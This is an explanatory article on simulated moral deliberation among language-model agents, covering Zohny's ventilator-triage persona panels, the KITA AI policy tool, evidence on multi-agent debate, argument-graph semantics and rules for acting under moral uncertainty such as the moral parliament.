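# Simulated moral deliberation among language-model agents

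## What is a simulated moral deliberation, and what is it for?

In a simulated moral deliberation, several copies of a language model argue about a question, each instructed to speak for a different moral view or group. It ends in a verdict, a vote or a record of where the speakers disagree. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) gave six such copies a pandemic scenario in which a regional health system in England has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients to need one within three days. The six spoke as a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a Catholic bioethicist, a care ethicist, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist. Each made an opening statement, replied to the others and cast a secret vote among four triage rules that Zohny had written in advance. Four speakers voted to rank patients by their chance of survival, with a lottery only when patients tied for the last machine.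 The nurse and the consequentialist preferred a rule under which a committee reassesses patients every 48 hours and may reassign the ventilator of a patient whose condition has worsened.

### The parts of a simulation

An *agent* is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Engineers often define the word more narrowly. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), an agent also plans, can use tools and keeps a memory from one exchange to the next. An agent's *base model* is the trained language model it runs on. All six of Zohny's agents ran on one base model, OpenAI's o3. This is common, though *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) also tested groups that mixed models from different families.

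A *persona* is the written description that tells an agent whose view to express. Its length and detail affect the agent's replies. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a classroom system whose designers first tried bare instructions, such as telling the model to adopt a deontological perspective, but the replies were vague. They then wrote characters with a history, such as a philosophy student with a background in political science who represents the deontological view.

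The *panel* is the set of agents that takes part in one deliberation, and the *protocol* is the set of rules for who speaks when, who sees what, how many rounds there are and how the exchange ends. Protocols vary considerably. Kaesberg and colleagues limited their agents' memory to messages from the previous two turns. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six agents deliberate together for three rounds and gave each the full transcript before it spoke.

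The *decision rule* turns the agents' final positions into one result. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules and three consensus thresholds (more than half, more than 66 per cent, and everyone). Rules that work for people can fail with agents. Under approval voting, where each voter may back any number of options, 59 per cent of discussions reached no decision, because the agents often approved everything. Some designers do without one overall result. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, built a tool for policymakers that treats unanswered objections as conceded and reports a failure to agree as a finding.

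### Whom the agents represent

An agent may speak for an ethical theory, a culture, an affected group or an individual citizen.

Ethical theories are the most abstract of the four. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the usual distinction between consequentialist theories, which hold that outcomes alone make an act right, and deontological theories, which hold that duties, rules or rights constrain people whatever the outcome. Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, holds that people should bring about the greatest total welfare. Kantian ethics, the best-known deontological theory, rules out any act that violates the Categorical Imperative, Kant's requirement that people act only on principles everyone could adopt and never use a person merely as a means. Virtue ethics focuses on what a person of good character would do and what lets human beings flourish.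 Care ethics starts from relationships and focuses on what people owe to those who depend on them. Contractualism holds that the correct moral rules are those no one could reasonably reject.

A sentence like this distinguishes the theories but doesn't specify how an agent should vote. Contractualists, for instance, disagree about risk, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. "Ex ante" contractualists judge a rule by each person's prospects beforehand. If a rule lets everybody drive on residential streets, each person gets a real convenience for a tiny risk, so nobody seems to have grounds to reject it. "Ex post" contractualists judge the rule by its results, which include catastrophic harm to a few people, who can object that no number of small conveniences outweighs that harm. A persona that only mentions contractualism leaves the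 choice between these views to the base model.

An agent that represents a culture voices the norms of a country, a community or a religious tradition. Zohny's Catholic bioethicist comes close, since its persona drew on Church doctrine as well as a moral principle. The disability-rights advocate and the nurse represent groups affected by a decision. In KITA AI, a language model proposes the relevant demographic categories and the value system behind each persona, unless the user supplies them. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that if a group is left off the list, no later stage can recover its perspective.

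The most concrete case is simulating individual citizens. Jang and colleagues used 640 invented Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. They also built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents to a 2017 public deliberation on whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors. A *digital twin* is an agent meant to answer as a particular real person would. These twins were based only on each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

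*Fidelity* is how well an agent's arguments and verdicts match the view it is meant to represent. The way to check it depends on what the agent represents. If the agent represents a theory, a philosopher can compare its arguments with the literature on that theory. If it represents a citizen, researchers can compare its answers with those the citizen has given or could give. If it represents a culture or a group, even a perfect agent could match only some of the members, because they disagree with one another.

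### From checkable answers to moral questions

The technique began as a way to get more correct answers out of a language model. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of one model answer a question separately. They then gave each copy the others' answers and told it to update its own, a step they could repeat. With three copies and two rounds, a ChatGPT-generation model's accuracy rose from 67 to 82 per cent on arithmetic and from 77 to 85 per cent on school mathematics. A majority vote among copies that never saw each other's answers reached only 69 and 81 per cent. The other tests also measured correctness, using chess moves, multiple-choice examination questions, and biographies of computer scientists that the team could check against known facts.

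Later work has made these gains look much smaller. A debate among three agents over three rounds generates nine answers, so a fair comparison is with one model that answers nine times and takes its most frequent answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) ran that comparison on 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points wherever there was room to improve, but it had no advantage over nine independent answers, which won by 2.3 points on one test of common-sense questions. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found the opposite, with debate ahead of repeated sampling by 70.0 to 68.7 per cent at comparable compute, though a method that merges the outputs of different models did better than both. Qian's review of the literature is sceptical of debate. Most of what debate adds on such tasks probably comes from the extra attempts, with the exchange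 of arguments contributing little or nothing.

All of these numbers depend on an answer key, and the ventilator question has none. Jang and colleagues point out that agreement among debaters is evidence of correctness on tasks with verifiable answers, but not in deliberation, "where no key exists". This matters because agents agree so readily. Du and colleagues found that their copies converged on a single answer almost every time, and described them as rather agreeable, perhaps as a result of training. A researcher can check whether the copies converged on the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but has no such check for the ventilator question.

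Whether agents change their minds does not show whether the arguments were good. Qian put 50 questions about political and social issues to groups of two or three agents and found that their final choice matched their first in more than 92 per cent of comparisons, however strongly the replies expressed agreement or disagreement. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, between 35 and 50 per cent of agents switched sides, but in five of the six models the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent could see only its own earlier speeches. Differences in protocol may explain part of the gap in switching between the two studies. Qian's agents could see the group's initial answers throughout, and Jang and colleagues found that a one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced switching.

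### Two older traditions

Moral simulations lack answer keys and try to compensate by drawing on two bodies of philosophical thought. One is deliberative democracy, which Jürgen Habermas did more than any other theorist to revive. It holds that people who impose laws on one another owe one another reasons. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson define it as government in which free and equal citizens and their representatives justify decisions by reasons that are mutually acceptable and accessible to all, reaching conclusions that bind everyone for the time being but remain open to challenge. Joshua Cohen's influential earlier account, which Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*, also describes public reasoning among equal citizens. A panel of agents copies the exchange of reasons but not the citizens, and nobody on the panel has to live under the result.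 Gutmann and Thompson, by contrast, distinguish deliberation from talk shows and academic seminars because it aims at a binding decision.

Philosophers who study *moral uncertainty* ask how a person should act when she does not know which ethical theory is correct. A doctor may be unsure whether a patient will survive, which is a question of fact, but she may also be unsure whether it is ever permissible to take a ventilator from one patient for the sake of another, which is a moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the discussion to a dispute among seventeenth-century theologians. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle that permits it is at least as probable as the one that forbids it. Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) brought the problem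 sustained attention. Some philosophers, such as Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that there is a problem. They argue that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her doubts about the principles.

### Four uses, and what each would have to prove

The most modest use is *argument surfacing*, which means running a simulation to list reasons and perspectives for people to inspect, without claiming who holds them or which are right. Zohny calls his outputs provocations for further human reflection. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call theirs a support tool, "not a decision procedure", and say that using it does not amount to consulting the population. It hardly matters whether the panel resembles real people, as long as it lists sound considerations that people would otherwise miss. The factual claims in the list also need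 checking, since Zohny found that his simulated care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately to support claims about moral distress and public confidence.

Predicting what a real public would conclude is a much stronger claim than surfacing arguments, and the evidence for it has to come from real people. For prediction, Jang and colleagues require that the agents start with the opinions of the population they represent and that what they hear from one another shapes their final opinions. Their agents produced varied arguments on both sides but did not reliably meet either condition. Jang and colleagues therefore treat surfacing arguments and predicting conclusions as separate uses that need separate validation, and their results are a good reason not to treat a thoughtful transcript as a forecast.

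Someone might instead want a simulated deliberation to recommend an action, such as which triage rule a hospital should adopt. The lack of a known correct answer matters most for this use. A designer can rerun the debate with other panels and base models to see whether the verdict holds. A verdict that changes would be a poor guide, but one that holds could still be an artefact of the simulation. When Zohny replaced two of his six personas, the new panel chose the same rule, but he notes that o3 itself may favour options that look fair and uncontroversial. A recommendation therefore needs an independent argument that its reasons are good. For public decisions, it also needs some account of why the people affected should accept a verdict they took no part in reaching.

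The remaining use is to guide someone who is morally uncertain. Suppose a person divides her *credence*, the probability she gives to a theory being true, equally between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent, and suppose she can save five people by killing one. To weigh the theories, she would have to know whether four extra deaths under utilitarianism are worse than one broken prohibition under the other theory, and it is far from clear that the theories share a scale. A *moral parliament* is meant to avoid this problem by giving each theory delegates in proportion to her credence and letting them bargain and vote. When agents play the delegates, the result depends on whether they state their theories faithfully and whether the bargaining rule is defensible. Opinion polls have no bearing on the result, which is meant only to follow from the credences of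 the person who asked.

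## How is a debate among moral personas set up and run?

Zohny's ventilator debates were a test of ADEPT, a system he published in May 2025 for running panels of personas on medical dilemmas. The user writes the scenario, the options and the personas. ADEPT then takes the agents through three rounds and keeps a record. Zohny offered the agents four rules for allocating the ventilators:

- The *reallocation rule* gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive. A committee reassesses patients every 48 hours and can move a ventilator from someone whose outlook has worsened to someone else.
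- The *lottery rule* also ranks patients by prognosis. If two patients tie, a lottery decides, with slightly better odds for people from deprived areas and for health service staff.
- The *one-time rule* ranks patients by prognosis once. A patient who gets a ventilator keeps it unless treatment becomes futile.
- The *key-worker rule* works like the reallocation rule but gives essential workers extra points.

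All four rules on the list rank patients by their chance of survival, so an agent that thinks survival scores are unfair to disabled people can say so but can't vote against using them. No option hands out ventilators by a pure lottery or in order of arrival, so the votes can't show whether a panel would have preferred either method.

### What a persona file contains

Each persona is a plain text file that anyone can read and edit. It states the persona's main principle, the core questions it asks about a proposal, its criteria for deciding, and its forbidden moves, which are things the agent must not argue or accept. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post about the project, Zohny also mentions reading lists. A file for a Kantian deontologist might look like this (the wording is an illustration, not Zohny's):

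| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Principle | Treat every patient as an end, never merely as a means to saving others. |
| Core questions | Could everyone accept the principle behind this rule? Does the rule use one patient for another's benefit? |
| Decision criteria | Prefer rules that treat all patients alike and honour commitments that doctors have already made to them. |
| Forbidden moves | Do not justify harming one patient by the number of lives it saves. |

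An agent that obeys the last entry can hardly support the reallocation rule, because the main argument for that rule is that it saves more lives. The agent's vote against reallocation therefore mostly reflects a choice made when the file was written. The entry is also only one reading of Kant. A Kantian could reply that doctors who reassign a ventilator do not use the patient who loses it as a means, since their plan would work just as well if that patient had never come to the hospital.

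A consequentialist's file leaves much more open, because an instruction to choose the rule with the best overall results doesn't specify how many patients die after losing a ventilator, how the staff cope or how the public reacts. The agent has to take those estimates from the base model or the other speakers, so it would probably change its vote more easily than an agent with a firm prohibition.

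The biographies in *Ethics Training Agents* give each agent more than a moral view. The care ethicist is a social welfare student who has volunteered in the community, and the pragmatist is an engineering student with a minor in media art and technology, so that agent also draws on whatever the base model associates with engineering students. ADEPT's fields are easier to check, because a philosopher can dispute the file line by line.

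### From opening statements to a secret ballot

After the opening statements and rebuttals, each agent votes in secret. It has read the arguments but can't see the votes already cast, so it can't simply follow them. ADEPT produces a summary and stores every prompt, reply and vote so that an outsider can trace who argued what.

The protocol has only one round of rebuttals, so agents cannot answer objections raised in that round. They also cannot amend a rule, combine two rules or bargain, though Zohny suggests all of this as future work. Speaking order and the voting rule may matter too. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) examines how the rules of an exchange can affect a moral verdict.

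### Two panels, one winning rule

Four personas took part in both of Zohny's debates. For the second, he replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a Kantian deontologist and a legal arbiter, and changed nothing else.

| Persona | Vote on the panel with the Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist | Vote on the panel with the deontologist and legal arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
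| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reallocation | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-time |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | not on panel |
| Kantian deontologist | not on panel | One-time |
| Legal arbiter | not on panel | Lottery |
| Total | Lottery 4, reallocation 2 | Lottery 4, one-time 2 |

The lottery rule won by four votes to two in both debates, and the key-worker rule got no votes. Three of the four personas that took part in both debates changed their votes. According to the abstract of Zohny's paper, all four changed their final positions, but his vote tables show the disability-rights advocate choosing the lottery rule both times.

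The arguments differed more than the result did. On the panel that included the Catholic bioethicist, both the disability-rights advocate and the care ethicist objected to any rule that takes a ventilator away from a patient who already has one. They worried about hidden bias in the survival scores and liked that the lottery could favour deprived areas. The Catholic bioethicist thought withdrawing a ventilator came too close to intentional killing. The nurse and the consequentialist argued that reallocation saves more lives and that safeguards could make it humane.

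On the panel with the legal arbiter, the debate turned to the law. The arbiter claimed that the reallocation and key-worker rules risked breaching UK law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The consequentialist then counted lawsuits, lost public trust and moral injury to staff against reallocation, and voted for the lottery rule. Moral injury is lasting distress at having done something one believes is wrong, in this case withdrawing ventilators. The nurse also voted for the lottery rule after the arbiter set out the legal consequences. The deontologist and the virtue ethicist held that duty and good character forbid taking a connected ventilator from one patient to benefit another, so they chose the one-time rule.

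The same policy won by the same margin on both panels. Zohny takes the comparison as evidence that the moral views on a panel can materially change the outcome even when the factual inputs stay the same, but his results do not support this if "outcome" means the recommended policy. The panels did differ in who supported the policy, why, and what the minority wanted, and a hospital would learn something from those differences. Two agents on the panel with the Catholic bioethicist would have let a committee take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Nobody on the panel with the legal arbiter voted for that, and its dissenters wanted an explicit promise that it would not happen.

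The factual inputs probably changed too. The scenario stayed the same, but the legal arbiter added claims about the law, and a consequentialist who believes them has reason to change her vote without changing any moral view. The shift in votes may therefore be an effect of the new information, whether or not it is true. Zohny's simulated care ethicist cited studies inaccurately, so a hospital should have a lawyer check the arbiter's claims before giving any weight to votes based on them.

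### What one debate per panel can show

Zohny ran only two debates, one with each panel. When he writes that the nurse changed its vote, he is comparing two separate debates in which an agent worked from the nurse's file. He did not rerun either panel to see how often the nurse's vote would change even with the same panel.

If each of the four continuing personas is evenly torn between two rules and votes independently of the others, two debates by the same panel would produce at least three changed votes about 31 per cent of the time. If each persona instead votes for its usual rule nine times out of ten, the figure drops to about 2 per cent. Three changed votes are therefore strong evidence of an effect only if the agents vote consistently, and one debate per panel can't show whether they do. Real agents also hear one another's arguments, so their votes may well shift together, which would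 make several changes at once more likely.

There is some evidence that these debates can reach different outcomes from nearly identical starting points. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy scenarios, each with three options, for 20 rounds, and aimed for 20 runs per condition. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. Committees running on GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's service still diverged between runs, even with identical instructions. The researchers then ran a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own hardware and removed every source of randomness, so that repeated runs matched exactly. Changing only the wording or formatting of a scenario, while keeping every fact and option, still often changed the final recommendation.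 Agents that judged the case once, without discussion, were often less sensitive to the wording.

These results do not translate directly to ADEPT, because Zohny's agents had far fewer rounds in which to drift apart and o3 may be steadier than either of those models. But Shimao and colleagues found that giving agents distinct roles, as ADEPT does with all its agents, made a committee less stable. In one health scenario, the gap between runs grew by roughly 5 per cent a round with roles and 2 per cent without them.

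ADEPT's log does not settle the question either, because it records only one of the debates that the same panel could have had. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* that even a debate that can be replayed word for word may be fragile. They looked for points in a five-agent debate where the model had two almost equally likely next words, nudged its internal state until it chose differently, and let the committee carry on. The later text differed in all 15 of these continuations, and the final decision differed in three. They picked these cases because the text had already changed, so the result shows that the decision can change but not how often it does.

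Two transcripts are enough to show that o3 can produce these arguments from these files, which is most of what matters if the goal is to surface arguments. They can't show that this panel would consistently choose the lottery rule, or that the legal arbiter caused the nurse's vote. To test those claims, Zohny would have to run each panel many times and replace one persona at a time, instead of two at once as he did. He could also write the arbiter's legal claims into the scenario and leave the arbiter out. If the nurse and the consequentialist still changed their positions, the legal information would explain the change better than the arbiter's perspective.

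### KITA AI and debates without a ballot

KITA AI, which Mayoral-Macau and colleagues presented in September 2026, automates two steps that Zohny did by hand, choosing the panel and writing the options. The user supplies a policy scenario, and the system produces both the proposals and the debate about them. It has three main parts. An agent builder turns the scenario into a list of stakeholders and writes their personas. A debate engine has them argue. One or more report engines then use the same transcript to assess the resulting proposals, each by a different value system, such as an established philosophical tradition or the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals. A minister could therefore see that a proposal does well on one set of values and badly on another, because the results aren't combined into an overall score.

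The debate engine is the part that differs most from ADEPT. It puts every proposal in the form the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), where a *claim* rests on *grounds* and a *warrant* explains why the grounds support the claim. For the reallocation rule, the claim is that hospitals should reassess patients every 48 hours. The grounds are that some patients get worse while others are waiting, and the warrant is that a ventilator should go where it is most likely to save a life. An agent that objects to an argument must quote it, which makes the argument harder to misrepresent.

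The engine stores all of this as an *argument graph*, in which each argument is a point and an arrow runs from each objection to the argument it attacks. Phan Minh Dung introduced this representation in 1995, with rules for deciding which arguments to accept. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which describes a system called LARA for recording scientific claims, explains a cautious version of these rules known as grounded semantics. One accepts every argument that has no attackers, marks every argument those attack as defeated, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been defeated, and repeats until nothing changes.

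*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) formally defines the set of accepted arguments, called the *grounded extension*. A set of arguments S *defends* an argument a if, for every argument that attacks a, some member of S attacks that attacker. Γ(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The calculation starts from the empty set, E₀ = ∅, and sets Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ) until two successive sets are the same. That final set is the grounded extension. It never contains two arguments that attack each other, and a given graph has only one.

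An unanswered objection defeats the proposal it attacks. Let P be the proposal to adopt the reallocation rule, and let O be the objection that the survival scores are biased against disabled patients. Nothing attacks O, so the empty set defends it and E₁ = {O}. Because O attacks P and nothing attacks O, P is never added to the set, and the procedure ends with O accepted and P defeated.

Now suppose an agent adds a reply, R, that the scores measure only survival over the next few weeks and ignore long-term disability. R attacks O and nothing attacks R, so E₁ = {R}. R defends P by attacking O, which gives E₂ = {R, P}. The next step adds nothing, so the proposal stands.

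Suppose finally that the disability-rights advocate answers that short-term scores are biased too, because doctors underestimate how well disabled patients recover. This strengthens O so that it attacks R, while R still attacks O. Every argument now has an attacker, so the empty set defends none of them and E₁ is empty. The procedure stops there, leaving P neither accepted nor defeated. LARA labels such a claim "contested" and uses "gap" for a claim that nobody has properly supported.

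Voting and argument graphs can produce different results. The nurse argued that reallocation saves more lives, but the panel with the Catholic bioethicist rejected this argument by four votes to two, and would have done so whether or not anyone had a good answer to it. In an argument graph, it stands until an agent attacks it. A single agent with an unanswered objection can also defeat a proposal that everyone else supports.

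That protects a minority, but it also lets a bad objection succeed if no one answers it. The outcome in Dung's method depends only on which arguments attack which, not on how good they are. The result therefore depends heavily on when the debate stops and how readily the agents reply. An objection made in the last round would win by default unless the protocol gave others a chance to respond. LARA has a partial safeguard, since it checks that each argument contains the support its rule of inference requires before counting it. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues do not describe such a check. They cite Dung but do not say which of his acceptance rules KITA AI uses, and their only summary is that a proposal survives if the arguments contradicting it "are aligned".

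### When the agents do not agree

Reporting a failure to agree, as KITA AI does, makes sense for moral questions. If a consequentialist and a Kantian understand each other and still disagree about withdrawing ventilators, forcing a consensus would hide their disagreement, which is what a policymaker most needs to know. Telling the system which values take priority could break the deadlock, but stakeholders often disagree about that ranking.

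Agents can also fail to agree because of the model they run on. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) describes simulated juries, modelled on the film *12 Angry Men*, in which 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. GPT-4o reached no verdict in any of its nine runs, even when the experimenters changed the instructions. Llama-4-Scout, whose agents were more willing to change their votes, reached a verdict once. The paper's proposed explanation is that heavy training for safety and consistency makes agents rigid. Comparing two models is weak evidence for this, since they differ in many other ways, but the experiment does show that a deadlock doesn't necessarily mean the values at stake can't be reconciled.

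A user of KITA AI would therefore want to know whether a disagreement persists when the base model changes, and whether the same objections go unanswered each time. This would be easy to test, because the system routes its calls through a service that offers many models, but Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no such test.

### What KITA AI leaves untested

In the KITA AI paper, a short system description, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that they tested three ways of using the system, but they give no results for any of them: no number of cases, no success rate and no comparison with a single model or a human panel. By default, the system takes a scenario and produces proposals. In *backtesting*, it receives a past policy debate and tries to reproduce the outcome by searching only web pages from before the debate ended. The base model's training data may still include the outcome, so a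 third use changes the details of the past scenario and checks whether the proposals change too.

That last check is a sensible way to catch a model that is repeating memorized history. Backtesting is harder to interpret. Governments choose policies for many reasons, including money, party discipline and lobbying, so reproducing their choices would not show that a system had weighed the arguments well. A system that reached a different conclusion might have found a better policy or made a mistake, and the historical record can't show which.

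It would be more useful to test the individual parts. Researchers could give the agent builder a policy whose affected groups are already well documented and count how many groups it misses. They could ask experts on each side whether they can answer the objections that KITA AI marks as conceded. They could run one scenario 20 times and see whether the same proposals survive. Since KITA AI is meant to help policymakers understand a disagreement, they could also ask officials who had used it and officials who had read an ordinary briefing to explain what each side wants and why, then compare their answers.

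## How does a moral parliament turn several theories into one decision?

Each persona in Zohny's debates had one vote. Equal votes make sense for a panel of interested parties, but a person who doesn't know which ethical theory is correct usually finds some theories more plausible than others and wants those to count for more. Philosophers have proposed several rules for turning her credences, or degrees of confidence in each theory, into a decision. The moral parliament is one of the newer rules, and it is easiest to understand after seeing the simpler ones and their faults.

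Suppose a doctor has to recommend a policy for a hospital with too few ventilators. She has three options:

- *Reallocation* (option A): doctors may move a ventilator at any time to a patient who is more likely to survive.
- *Time limits* (option B): each patient agrees on admission to a fixed period on the ventilator, after which doctors may move it.
- *No removal* (option C): a patient keeps the ventilator for as long as she needs it.

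The doctor's credence is 0.5 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in a Kantian theory and 0.2 in care ethics. Each theory gives every option a score for how strong the moral reasons in its favour are, which philosophers call its *choiceworthiness*. These scores are only an illustration:

| | Credence | A: reallocation | B: time limits | C: no removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
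| Kantian theory | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Care ethics | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

### Following one theory or one option

The simplest rule, *my favourite theory*, is to do whatever the most likely theory recommends. Under this rule, the doctor would choose reallocation. The rule's main attraction is that she wouldn't have to compare a utilitarian score with a Kantian one.

However, the result depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she realises that there are two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts lives and one that counts years of life. She gives each a credence of 0.25, and both score the three policies as before. The Kantian theory is now her favourite, so she should choose no removal, although her opinion of utilitarianism as a whole hasn't changed. In an example from Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), someone is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism,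 divided equally among ten versions, and 10 per cent sure of ethical egoism. They would have to act as an egoist, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent.

A related rule, *my favourite option*, is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. If each theory permits only its top-scoring policy, reallocation has a 0.5 probability of being permissible, however many versions of utilitarianism the doctor distinguishes. The rule still doesn't account for how much is at stake, so she would choose reallocation even if it were only slightly better than time limits under utilitarianism and a grave wrong under the Kantian theory.

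### Averaging the scores

The best-supported rule, *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, takes the stakes into account. The doctor multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds up the results:

EC(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a)

Here pᵢ is her credence in theory i and uᵢ(a) is the score that theory gives option a. Reallocation gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4, time limits get 7.3 and no removal gets 4.2, so she chooses time limits. Defenders of the rule see no good reason to treat moral doubt differently from doubt about facts, which people already handle this way. For example, a doctor who is unsure whether a drug will work weighs each possible outcome by its probability.

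*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses a casino to explain a weak point in the analogy. A gambler can average the possible results because they are all sums of money, but ethical theories have no obvious common unit. Some deontological theories only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, while some versions of utilitarianism only rank outcomes as better or worse.

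The Kantian scores in the table run from 0 to 10, but nothing in the theory requires that scale. Multiplied by ten, they become 0, 60 and 100. The options stay in the same order, and the gap between time limits and no removal is still two-fifths of the whole range. Yet the doctor's decision changes:

| | Expected choiceworthiness, original scores | Expected choiceworthiness, Kantian scores × 10 |
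|---|---|---|
| A: reallocation | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| B: time limits | **7.3** | 23.5 |
| C: no removal | 4.2 | **31.2** |

The option of no removal wins once the multiplier passes about 3.6. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale to another, and philosophers disagree about whether such a reason could exist.

A common remedy is to rescale every theory so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 1. Time limits then win with 0.73, whatever scale the doctor started from. However, the result now depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth policy that scores −990 under utilitarianism and the same as reallocation under the other two theories. Nobody has any reason to choose it, but it stretches the utilitarian scale so far that the original three policies get almost the same utilitarian score. The no-removal policy then beats time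 limits by 0.90 to 0.88.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a similar problem for a grant-maker who receives an application for pointless experiments on rats. They suggest leaving out *Pareto-dominated* options when rescaling. An option is Pareto-dominated if another is at least as good according to every theory and better according to at least one. Leaving these out removes the fourth policy and restores time limits.

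### Fanaticism

Even if theories share a scale, averaging can let a theory that a person hardly believes decide what she does, a problem known as *fanaticism*. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One contains a collapsed person. The other is closed, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its four residents are inside. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which scores the closed room at −1 and the open one at −2. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory that treats the duty to respond to a visible emergency as nearly absolute and scores the rooms at −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open one, so the robot goes to the open room because of a theory it considers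 almost certainly false.

Szabo and colleagues prove that averaging is as vulnerable to fanaticism as a rule can be, and they offer two replacements. One drops the most extreme scores before averaging. The other ranks options by their median score, weighted by credence, and they show that it is never fanatical. But when a person considers only two theories, the median rule follows whichever has more than half her credence, regardless of the stakes.

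It is also not obvious that low-credence theories should always lose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost certain of consequentialism but hesitates to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because the act would be terrible if she were wrong. They also imagine a woman who thinks insects almost certainly can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to them, because there are about 10¹⁹ insects. Most people would find the first decision sensible and the second absurd, but the same calculation supports both.

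### Delegates and a pretended lottery

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the parliament as a way to take stakes into account without averaging. Bostrom (2009) explained in the blog post *Moral uncertainty* that even a theory with low credence, and so few delegates, can have influence, because its delegates can win on the issues most important to the theory by conceding others. In his example, a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. He presented the idea as a metaphor that he and Ord did not think "literally and exactly correct".

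Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats would never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore proposed that the delegates believe the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Newberry and Ord call this *proportional chances voting*. The parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, so the person never has to act on a random draw.

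In the ventilator case, 100 delegates would divide into 50 utilitarians, 30 Kantians and 20 care ethicists. If they make no deal, each group votes for its favourite policy and expects a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of reallocation, 30 per cent of no removal and 20 per cent of time limits. The average score each group expects from this lottery is lower than its score for time limits:

| Delegates | Expected score from the lottery | Score for time limits |
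|---|---|---|
| 50 utilitarians | 6.4 | 7 |
| 30 Kantians | 4.2 | 6 |
| 20 care ethicists | 4.8 | 10 |

Every group gains if all 100 delegates vote for time limits, so they should reach that deal. If the Kantian scores were multiplied by ten, the Kantian delegates would compare 42 with 60 and still agree. No delegate has to compare a Kantian score with a utilitarian one, and a theory can't gain influence just because its numbers are large.

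Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. Suppose two theories each score their own favourite option 10 and the other's favourite 0, and both score a third option 4. Averaging never selects the third option, because one of the other two averages at least 5 whatever the credences. A parliament could select it, but this is unlikely under the lottery they propose if the credences are equal. Each side then expects a score of 5 from the lottery, so it would accept a certain 4 only if it disliked risk.

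### The bargain as a formula

"Delegates bargain" doesn't say which deal they strike when several would benefit everybody. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside and use a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. They choose the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − u₁(d))^p₁ × (u₂(a) − u₂(d))^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − uₙ(d))^pₙ

where d is the *disagreement point*, or default, which is what happens if bargaining fails. Each bracket measures how much better the option is than the default according to one theory, and the credence is the exponent. Options that are worse than the default according to any theory are out of the running.

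If the lottery is the default, time limits give gains of 0.6 for utilitarianism, 1.8 for the Kantian theory and 5.2 for care ethics. Reallocation is worse than the lottery for the Kantians, and no removal is worse than the lottery for the utilitarians, so only time limits remain. Multiplying the Kantian scores by ten multiplies every option's product by 10^0.3, or about 2, so their order doesn't change. Splitting utilitarianism into two versions also changes nothing, because x^0.25 × x^0.25 = x^0.5.

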